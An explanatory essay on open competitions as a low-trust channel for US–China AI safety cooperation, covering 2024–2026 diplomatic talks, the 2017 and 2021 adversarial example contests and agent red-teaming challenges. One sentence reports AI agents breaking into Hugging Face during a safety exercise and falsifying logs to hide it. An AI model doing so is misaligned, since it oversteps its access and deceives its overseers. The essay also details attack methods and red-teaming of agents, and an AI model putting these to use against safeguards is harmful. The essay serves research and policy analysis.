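# Open competitions as a low-trust channel for US–China AI safety cooperation

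## What is a low-trust channel, and how do the United States and China talk about AI safety today?

An open competition is a contest with published rules and a common scoring method that eligible people at home or abroad may enter. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the organiser might ask entrants to coax a language model into giving instructions it should refuse to give, or to build a defence against this, and then rank the results. In such a contest, American and Chinese researchers can work on the same problem without an agreement between their governments, and without sharing secrets or believing that the other country means well.

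The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and each government sees AI as a strategic asset that it would rather not help the other improve. But someone can misuse a model built in one country to cause catastrophic harm in any other, as Singer argued in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rivals who share a danger but distrust each other could use a *low-trust channel*, which is a way to exchange something useful without relying on each other's honesty, goodwill or discretion, and an open competition might serve as one.

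### The vocabulary

*Red teaming* is deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A contest needs a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare attempts. The organiser may hold back some of the material as a *hidden test set* so that entrants cannot prepare for it. Entrants' access depends on which model they attack. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of its time, and outsiders can usually use it only on its developer's terms. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* and run tests without the developer's consent.

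A benchmark score measures something narrow, and whether that is worth measuring depends on a *threat model*, a statement of who might cause harm, with what means, access and aims. *Joint threat modelling* is when two parties write one together, and to do it well each has to tell the other what it is afraid of. A good red-teamer also has *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up by working with someone and find hard to write down. Much of the field is *dual use*, meaning it serves both protective and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. For example, a developer can use a list of prompts that break a model's safeguards to repair those safeguards, but a criminal can use the same list to get around them.

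*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of cooperation, coordination and collaboration. *Coordination* means pursuing agreed goals separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about AI without any joint effort to act on it. *Collaboration* means doing the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. A competition falls somewhere between the two, since entrants work separately on the same task, which somebody else has set.

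### Why a channel can be useful without trust

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Sharing them benefited the United States even if the two governments distrusted each other, because a Soviet accident could have started a war. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

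Most exchanges are harder than that one, because "trust" means several things. Trusting the other side's honesty means believing that what it reports is true. Trusting its discretion means believing that it will keep confidential information to itself. Trusting its intentions means believing that it won't use what it receives, such as a research result or a login, against the giver. A rival can deserve one kind of trust and not another. For example, a truthful laboratory may still pass everything it hears to its country's army.

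The Open Skies Treaty, under which member states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, shows how rules can substitute for all three. The observing state looked for itself, so it did not need the other's word. The observed state could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own, and the parties had fixed the sensors' resolution in advance, so it knew roughly the most that a hostile visitor could learn. Rules like these reduce the need for trust but don't eliminate it, because someone still has to certify the sensors, and in a competition someone still has to run the scoring.

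### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers at Western institutions, name four risks that a state might see in safety cooperation with a rival. They do not claim that the list is complete.

- Cooperation may advance everyone's capabilities. Safety work sometimes makes models better at other things too. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that wanted such gains for itself alone would object, and some research of this kind may be unwise even for one country working by itself.
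- Cooperation may advance the rival's capabilities in particular. The rival may put the results to better use, or learn from the knowledge and resources that its partner brings to the project. This worries whichever state leads, or thinks it does.
- Cooperation may expose sensitive information. To estimate what AI-driven cyberattacks could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know that infrastructure in depth, and a foreign partner would come to know it as well. Tests of whether a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty.
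- Cooperation may give an opening for harmful acts. A partner with access to a shared system could plant a backdoor, a hidden way in for later, or misuse computing power that the other side has lent it.

These four tests apply to any channel between rivals, including a competition, but no single remedy addresses all the risks they cover. Advancing everyone's capabilities is a risk even between close allies, so rules against cheating and leaking do not reduce it. The tests also don't measure whether a channel is useful, and one that carried no information would pass all four. Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperation to later work.

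They also compared areas of research, and judged that verification mechanisms (ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into its training) and shared protocols would be easier to open to a rival than shared infrastructure or evaluations. A contest in attacking and defending models is a kind of evaluation, so it belongs to the harder group, and its format would have to make it safe between rivals.

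### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Talks between governments are called Track I, while regular unofficial talks between experts of two countries are called a *Track II dialogue*. The American and Chinese presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023, and the first Track I dialogue devoted to it took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both governments described the Geneva meeting politely afterwards, but it produced no joint statement, project or rules.

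Singer, who is also one of Bucknall's co-authors, attributes the failure to the delegations' different aims. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The list of participants in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* is consistent with this account. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from agencies with technical expertise, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers that China treated AI, much as it had treated climate, as another way to stabilize the relationship. At the meeting, the Chinese side objected to the controls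 on AI chips, and the American side complained about China's misuse of AI.

In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then said little about the subject, and after Donald Trump returned to office, they argued mainly about chips.

The United States and China discussed AI again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that they were hard to impose while the two countries were competing. On 19 May, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Singer, writing on the eve of the summit, thought a conversation about extreme risks had become possible because Chinese institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab had begun to test for them too. He wanted the two sides to compare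 how they structure their red teams, but to withhold how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data and any specialist knowledge in dual-use fields like biology.

Trade negotiators held the new dialogue as part of their wider talks, whereas diplomats had held the Geneva talks. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), although these were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold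 first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

Xi arrived at the White House four days later. The two leaders agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry used "AI". Stan pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said that such a dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

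The missing definition is a practical obstacle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) getting into websites in the other country without permission. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

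If agents like these reached Chinese infrastructure, Washington could call to explain that it was an accident, but Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who raised this problem in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A hotline is better than silence, but it depends on trust in the caller's honesty, and Triolo expects its durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

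In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, set out possible topics for the November round in a post carried by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. One was a common scale for grading AI risks, so that both sides would mean the same thing by a "major risk". Another was a set of duties for the incident channel, covering which events to report, how soon, and what should happen if a government fails to report them. The account also called for more countries to have a voice, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's warning.

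In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described something closer to researchers' daily work. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is a cautious step, because a government can describe how it organises a test without handing over the test questions, the results or the model. But the other government has no way to tell how closely the description matches what the first one does.

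Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries protested. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account relayed in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

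American officials made the more specific claims the next day, in spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI.

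Both governments had confirmed that the November round would take place on the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That report is the only source for the date. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met or, if they did, whether they compared any testing practices.

The two governments took two and a half years to get from their Geneva talks to a promise to exchange testing practices. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. Academic cooperation between the two countries has gone much further than official cooperation, as Bucknall and colleagues observe. Experts also meet in Track II dialogues, and some have proposed joint tests of AI models. None of this work needs to wait for an agreed definition of an incident.

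## How can a competition work when the entrants do not trust one another?

Entrants in an open competition never have to deal with one another. Each submits its work to an organiser, who tests it on material that no entrant has seen and ranks the results using a formula published beforehand. A team that suspects all the others of lying can still trust the ranking if it trusts the organiser.

### The common task method

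This arrangement comes from American speech research, where the distrust was between scientists and their funders. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs attacked speech recognition as a field sustained by promises. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor," he wrote (quoted in University of Pennsylvania lecture slides, 2020). He had already made a similar complaint about machine translation, which helped to end most American research on it.

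In 1985 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, resumed funding speech and language technology through a programme its managers had designed to guard against "glamour and deceit". Mark Liberman, a computational linguist, calls their solution the *common task method*. Every team works on the same problem with the same public training data, and a referee automatically scores the finished systems on data the teams have never seen. When DARPA adopted the method for machine translation, it hired the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to prepare the secret data and score the systems.

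In Liberman's summary of the experience, error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year until they levelled off, mostly through many small improvements. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) credits much of the field's development to a series of programmes in which DARPA and the National Security Agency set increasingly hard tasks. The teams started in the early 1990s with an artificial vocabulary of 1,000 words, reached reasonable accuracy on unrestricted dictation by the middle of the decade, and then moved on to news broadcasts and spontaneous telephone calls. Speech researchers still widely use scoring procedures and file formats from NIST's evaluations, according to *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025).

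DARPA's managers wanted protection against exaggerated claims, so the common task method mainly removes the need to trust entrants' honesty. A contest between geopolitical rivals also has to deal with entrants who might leak what they learn or use it to do harm.

### Why a security test needs an opponent

A secret set of recordings is a fair test of a speech recogniser because the recordings don't change in response to it, whereas attackers adapt to the system they are attacking. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a report on a 2018 contest, compares the problem to cryptography, where the real test of a system is how well it withstands attacks designed specifically against it.

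Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, had organised a contest on this principle a year earlier for NeurIPS (then called NIPS), a leading machine learning conference. It was about *adversarial examples*, pictures altered so slightly that a person may not notice, but which an image classifier gets wrong. As Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, researchers found it hard to judge such work on their own. Someone who tests a new defence against attacks they chose themselves may not have tried the one that breaks it. Someone whose new attack succeeds can't be sure it is strong, because they may have set up the defence badly.

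In a contest, the opposition comes from independent teams that each have an incentive to win. Distrust is useful here because a rival will try to break a defence that a friendly colleague might test too gently.

### The 2017 contest, step by step

The contest had three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, teams tried to make a classifier give any wrong label. In the targeted attack track, they tried to make it give a particular wrong label, such as "teapot" for a picture of a dog. In the defence track, they built classifiers to label altered pictures correctly.

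The organisers began by fixing the threat model. An attacker could alter a picture but knew little or nothing about the classifier that would receive it, and could not send it trial pictures. Preferred Networks, a Japanese company with a team in the contest, explained that an attack could change the red, green and blue values of each pixel only up to a set amount, ε. These values run from 0 to 255, and the organisers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of pictures, so the largest change they allowed was about 6% of the range. They also fixed the metric in advance, so no team could choose one afterwards that favoured its own method. This removes one reason to rely on a rival's honesty, and no team has to tell the others which attacks it fears.

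The drawback is that the contest tests only what the organiser chose to test. Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to resist small changes across a picture may fail when someone makes large changes to the background. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with a large prize pool that would not limit attackers to small changes. Ian Goodfellow, one of the 2017 organisers, was a co-author.

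Every team then received the same 1,000 practice images, with sample attacks, sample defences and a program for scoring them against each other. The images were compatible with ImageNet, a standard collection in image recognition, so teams could start from existing classifiers. No team had to trust a rival to supply data that had not been tampered with. The organisers scored three optional development rounds in August and September on the practice images, so a team could not learn about the secret images by submitting repeatedly.

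Teams uploaded programs rather than results through Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests, and the organisers ran them. An attack program took in a picture and returned an altered version, while a defence program returned a label. This most directly replaces trust in the teams' honesty, because nobody has to accept a team's own account of how well its method works. It also protects secrets during the contest. When the attackers built their programs, they did not know that the second-placed defence resized each picture at random and padded it with blank pixels before classifying it.

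The organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, had to run code written by strangers, so their first technical problem was protecting against malicious programs. They ran each program inside a Docker container, an isolated software environment with no access to their own systems or the outside world. Each program had 500 seconds to process 100 images. If an attack changed an image by more than the rules allowed, the organisers' system reduced the change to the limit. The organisers therefore did not have to trust entrants to submit harmless code or to keep to the limit.

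The pictures for the final round came from a secret set of 5,000. The organisers had collected images that were not in any public dataset, labelled them with a classifier and checked the labels by hand. A team could not have memorised the answers without a leak, so rivals did not have to trust one another not to do so.

Contest organisers often make the reward depend on disclosure, though the 2017 adversarial contest did not. NIPS (2017) listed no monetary prizes for it, only an invitation for the best entrants to give a talk or show a poster. Another contest at the same conference, on placing advertisements, did have such a condition. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS '17 Workshop* (2017), the three leading teams had to hand over their models and training scripts under an open-source licence to be eligible for prizes. The organisers would rerun the code to check that it matched the leaderboard,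 and the teams had to describe their methods at a workshop. The 2018 successor to the adversarial contest was stricter, since entrants had to release their code as open source to be eligible for final scoring at all, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018). Such a rule lets a losing team study the winner's method without depending on the winner's goodwill.

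In a more recent contest format, entrants send messages to a language model without receiving a copy of it, so its developer does not have to trust them with the trained parameters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one such contest, the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025, in which people from around the world used a website to attack 22 models, some of them not yet public.

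A later contest on the same website had 464 participants and 13 models, including models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers gave the models random false names, different for each participant, to reduce bias in which ones people attacked. A participant who wanted to embarrass the other country's developers would at least have had to work out which models those developers had made.

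### How entrants test one another

In the 2017 contest, every defence faced every attack. The score of a non-targeted attack $a$ was

$$\text{score}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d\in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))\neq y_k\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of defences, $N$ the number of secret images, $I_k$ one of those images and $y_k$ its true label. The attack turns the image into $a(I_k)$, and the defence gives the altered image a label, $d(a(I_k))$. The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. The score is therefore the share of all trials in which the attack fooled the defence. For a targeted attack, the bracket equals 1 only if the defence gives the particular label that the attacker was told to produce. The score of a defence $d$ was

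$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k))=y_k\big]$$

where $A$ contains the attacks of both kinds. The organisers left any program that crashed or ran out of time on some images out of the set used to score its opponents. Without this rule, an attacker could have gained points by making a defence crash, which has nothing to do with accuracy.

In this invented example, three attacks each alter the same 100 images, and three defences try to label them. The cells under each attack show how many images each defence labels correctly.

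| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Defence's score | Defence's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence X | 98 | 97 | 30 | 75% | 30% |
| Defence Y | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70% | 60% |
| Defence Z | 62 | 40 | 18 | 40% | 18% |
| Attack's score | 20% | 31% | 64% | | |

Attack C wins its track because it fools the three defences on 70, 40 and 82 out of 100 images, an average of 64%. Defence X has the best average score and wins its track, although attack C fools it on 70 images. Someone who expected a determined attacker would do better with defence Y, which never scores below 60%. Because a defence's score depends on which attacks are entered, X would have scored 97.5% without attack C, and its weakness would have gone unnoticed.

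### What happened in 2017

The final round drew 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, came first in all three tracks. The table compares its scores with those of the best baseline, or sample program, that the organisers supplied. The worst case is an entry's result against the opponent it handled worst.

| Track | Entries | Best baseline | Tsinghua's score | Tsinghua's worst case |
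|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | 91 | 34.6% | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Targeted attack | 65 | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0% |
| Defence | 107 | 77.3% | 95.3% | 11.8% |

Judging from the raw scores, 145 attacks and 105 defences ran without failing and so counted towards their opponents' results. Each defence therefore had to label 725,000 pictures altered by rival attacks, far more than one laboratory could have arranged for itself.

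Tsinghua's defence ran each picture through a "denoiser", a neural network that estimates the alteration and subtracts it, before passing the picture to the classifiers. The team trained the denoiser to make the cleaned picture produce activations inside a classifier similar to those from the unaltered picture, whereas an ordinary denoiser is trained only to match the pixels. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team gathered 14 kinds of attack for the training and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

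The winning attack addressed a different problem, which was how to fool a classifier that the attacker has never seen. An ordinary iterative attack changes a picture in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the error of a classifier the attacker does have. The result often fools that classifier and no other. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), the Tsinghua researchers described a method that also carries forward the directions of the earlier steps:

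$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

$J$ measures the classifier's error on the altered picture $x_t$ with true label $y$, and its gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which that error grows fastest. $g$ is a running total of these directions, $\mu$ sets how much weight the old ones keep, and $\alpha$ is the step size. For the non-targeted track, the team set $\mu$ to 1, took ten steps, and attacked eight known classifiers at once, reasoning that a change that fools all eight will probably fool another classifier too.

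Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical systems may be reasonably robust when the attacker can't see inside the model. The worst-case results make this look optimistic. At least one attack cut the winning defence to 11.8% accuracy. Even the defence with the best worst-case accuracy fell to 53.6%, and it ranked only 24th on average. A real attacker doesn't have to use an average attack, although one who can't test attacks beforehand may not know which to choose. The 2018 contest made testing possible by letting attackers query each model up to 1,000 times per image.

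### The trust that remains

The rules reduce how much entrants must trust one another, but entrants mostly have to trust the organiser instead. All three organisers listed on the 2017 conference page had Google addresses. They held the secret images, ran the scoring and received every team's code, so Tsinghua's researchers had to trust Google not to misuse an unpublished method or favour another team. Sponsorship raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 challenge, and their models were among those attacked.

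An organiser can help earn this trust through its rules. In 2018, employees of the organising groups could enter but could not win prizes. Outsiders can also check a ranking if they have enough of the results. After the 2017 contest, a third party ranked the attacks again with a method resembling PageRank, Google's formula for ordering web pages. Preferred Networks' team moved from fourth place to first because its attack did especially well against strong defences. Nobody had cheated, but the organisers had also chosen the scoring formula, and it gave equal credit for beating a strong defence and a weak one.

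Organisers have no settled standard for what to disclose. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) reports a survey about contests in language processing, in which respondents tended to favour a common framework for explaining to participants what a contest involves. Of the 25 who commented, 16 agreed and 9 disagreed, partly because they found the word "framework" unclear. Better explanations would help foreign entrants but would not reveal an organiser who cheated.

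The entrants also have to believe that the test set stayed secret. If someone had passed the 5,000 images to one team, that team's score would have looked like the result of a very good method. Sometimes the organiser has to trust the entrants too. In the 2017 advertising contest, the rules barred teams from reverse-engineering the hidden data from public sources, which works only if people are honest or fear being caught.

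Someone has to enforce eligibility rules too. In DrivenData's *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*, each person could use only one account, and the company running the contest could disqualify anyone who used more. Such limits matter when entrants supply each other's tests, because a team could enter decoy attacks designed to hurt a rival's defence and spare its own. In 2017 the second-placed defence was about three percentage points behind Tsinghua's. The second-placed team would have needed at least five decoys to overtake it, even if each one fooled Tsinghua's defence on every image and its own on none. A single dishonest entry has little effect in a field of 145, but would be enough to decide a contest among three. An organiser that can exclude cheats can also exclude whole groups of people, and entrants have to accept how it uses that power.

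A score proves that a method worked on the test, but it proves nothing about its author's intentions, including whether they meant to enter their best work. Only the final round counted in 2017, so a team could keep a strong method out of the development rounds without hurting its result. Keeping the method out of the final as well would have made little sense for a university group that wanted a talk at a leading conference. But a government laboratory with an attack that broke every defence would have had good reason to withhold it, and Tsinghua's defence would still have scored 95.3% because it would never have faced that attack.

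## Which benchmarks and methods have competitions passed between the two communities?

Tsinghua's researchers won all three tracks in 2017 and published their methods, along with the code for their defence. Their winning attack extended two earlier methods from the US side. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* attributes the first, an attack called the fast gradient sign method, to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, and the second, an iterative version of it, to Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. Goodfellow and Kurakin also helped organise the contest.

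### Two methods from the 2017 contest

The fast gradient sign method calculates once, from the original picture, whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by the full permitted amount. The calculation is often inaccurate for so large a change, so the attack fails on many pictures even when the attacker has the classifier. The iterative version avoids this by recalculating after each small step, but the resulting changes are too specific to one classifier to work well on others.

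Momentum is a technique for training neural networks that keeps part of each earlier step, which helps the calculation get past small bumps and dead ends. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the Tsinghua team and a colleague at Intel's laboratory in China applied it to attacks. The update rule in the previous section reinforces directions that recur from step to step and cancels out erratic ones. When μ, the weight on the earlier steps, is 0, the method is the same as the ordinary iterative attack.

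The table shows how often each attack succeeded when the attacker had only Inception v3, an image classifier. The classifier in the last column is a version of Inception v3 hardened through *ensemble adversarial training*, which adds altered pictures to the training data, including pictures designed to fool other classifiers.

| Attack | Inception v3 (attacker has it) | Inception v4 (unseen) | ResNet-152 (unseen) | Hardened Inception v3 (unseen) |
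|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

Momentum roughly doubled the iterative attack's success on classifiers that the attacker had never seen, and cost nothing on the one the attacker had. To attack several classifiers at once, as they did in the contest, the researchers combined the classifiers' *logits*, the raw scores that each one gives to the possible labels before turning them into probabilities:

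$$l(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x)$$

Here $l_k(x)$ is the set of scores from classifier $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, with the weights adding to 1. The attack treats the combined scores as if they came from a single classifier. The researchers found this worked better than averaging the classifiers' probabilities or errors.

Tsinghua's defence came from a discovery about denoisers. In one test, an ordinary denoiser, trained to reduce the pixel difference $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert$ between the original picture $x$ and the cleaned picture $\hat{x}$, cut the average difference from 0.0177 to 0.0140, but the classifier's accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. The remaining alteration was tiny, and it grew as it passed through the classifier's layers until it changed the label. The researchers called this *error amplification*. They trained their own denoiser to reduce a different quantity:

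$$L=\lVert f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\rVert$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the classifier's activations in layer $l$, and the researchers chose a layer near the output. The denoiser therefore learns to remove the parts of the alteration that the classifier would have magnified, even if it leaves other traces in place.

The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, used the classifier but ignored the denoiser in front of it. An attacker who knew about the denoiser could have attacked both together.

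The two methods fared differently afterwards. In 2021 the same Tsinghua group helped run a contest with 30 defences, all of which relied on adversarial training. The organisers considered that approach the state of the art, noting that stronger attacks had soon defeated most other kinds of defence. It also suited attacks that use gradients. The momentum attack, however, became one of the standard attacks in the benchmark that followed the contest, and the winning team in a second contest that year built on it too. Two of the winners were at Peking University, and the third, Hongyang Zhang, was at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

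Researchers disagreed about whether the 2017 results showed that the momentum attack was a serious threat to hardened models. The Tsinghua researchers claimed to be the first to show that ensemble adversarial training leaves a classifier vulnerable to attackers who can't see inside it. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by the organisers of the 2018 contest, drew the opposite conclusion from 2017, that this training defends effectively against attacks carried over from other classifiers. The table above partly supports both views, since momentum doubled the success rate against the hardened classifier, but only to 15.1%. Tsinghua's stronger claim is based on attacks against several classifiers at once.

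### What the Chinese hosts of 2021 passed outward

In early 2021, Tsinghua's group and the security division of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, ran two contests alongside a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. According to CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems*, the workshop aimed to bring together experts in computer vision, security and robust learning. The hosts looked for entrants abroad. The page on Alibaba's Tianchi contest platform, *CVPR-2021 AIC-VI*, listed the rules in English, $100,000 in prizes and a requirement that winners hand over their models and code. Hang Su of Tsinghua sent *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (2021) to a mailing list for vision researchers.

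It is less clear whether a Western institution helped organise the contests. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) credits only Tsinghua and Alibaba, but *CVPR Competition 6 Summary*, by an entrant who blogs as c0ldstudy, names the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as Tsinghua's co-organiser.

In the first contest, entrants attacked defended classifiers to find each defence's worst case. Unlike in 2017, they could use the target model's gradients and logits. They practised on 15 known defences, and the organisers then tested the best 100 teams on 15 secret ones, so that nobody could tailor an attack to a particular model. The organisers scored attacks with the 2017 formula and capped computation at an average of 100 gradient calculations per image.

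This cap shaped the winning method. Three researchers at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China wrote that they had to use a limited number of calculations effectively. They therefore gave up early on pictures that looked too hard to alter successfully and spent the effort on the others. Attackers also commonly restart many times from random points, but these researchers started in a better direction that they had found.

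In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) turned the winning entry into a general tool for testing defences. The tool records which starting directions led to successful attacks on a given defence and favours similar ones afterwards. Liu and colleagues compared it with earlier tools, including AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that many researchers already used. On nearly 50 defences, their tool found more failures in every case and needed about a tenth as many steps on average. These figures come from the tool's developers, but others can check them using the published code.

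After the contest, the organisers set up a public benchmark on ARES, Tsinghua's platform for testing robustness, to which anyone could upload an attack or a defence. It included the contest's top five attacks. Much of what it measured came from abroad, such as defences by the American researchers Aleksander Mądry and Dan Hendrycks and their colleagues. But the hosts had also chosen many of their own. Seven of the 15 secret defences came from papers led by Tianyu Pang or Yinpeng Dong, who both belonged to the Tsinghua group. Foreign entrants were therefore partly measuring themselves against the host laboratory's own work, though this isn't evidence of unfairness, because every attacker faced the same 15 defences.

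The second contest used a threat model like the one Brown, Carlini and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Entrants could change a picture as much as they liked, provided that a person would still see the same object in it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring. In the first two stages, a program combined the attack's success rate with two automatic measures of how natural the pictures looked. In the final, the organisers ran each team's method on 5,000 private pictures. Five human annotators voted on whether each altered picture still showed the same thing, and five rated its quality.

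The winning team wanted the smallest alteration that would fool a classifier it couldn't see. It split the classifiers it had into two groups, attacked the first with the momentum method, and tested the result on the second. If a small alteration did not fool the second group, the team tried a larger one. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) later presented this approach. The contest report had already described it, giving every reader the same access to it and to the methods of the four runners-up, including the fifth-placed team from the Army Engineering University of the People's Liberation Army.

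The advertised size of these contests overstates how many people took part. The winners of one reported that they came first out of 1,559 teams, but Chen and colleagues received their 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams. The other contest had more than 1,600 teams and about 2,500 submissions, of which Dong and colleagues counted roughly 100 as high-quality attacks. The American presence in that group of researchers was small, with two at Indiana University Bloomington and one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

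### Contests in attacking language models

Safety benchmarks for language models, such as *HarmBench* (2024), used to focus mostly on single messages to a chatbot. An AI agent can also send emails, spend money or change files, so it can fail in more ways, and its developer needs to know about failures that occur only after several steps.

In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge of 2025, participants tried to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 ways, such as revealing a patient's medical records to someone else. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted the challenge, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor. The organisers released the 44 target behaviours in four waves. An automated judge scored the attempts, and staff at the UK institute reviewed appeals. The institute's American counterpart served as co-judge.

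Gray Swan (2025) reported about 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, whose names participants did not know. It paid $171,800 in prizes to 161 people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports almost 2,000 participants. Participants broke every model many times and found at least one way to produce each of the 44 behaviours.

None of this shows that anything passed between Americans and Chinese. Gray Swan listed the leading participants by username, without their countries, so outsiders can't tell whether any were Chinese. The models' developers were all American except Cohere (Canadian) and Mistral (French).

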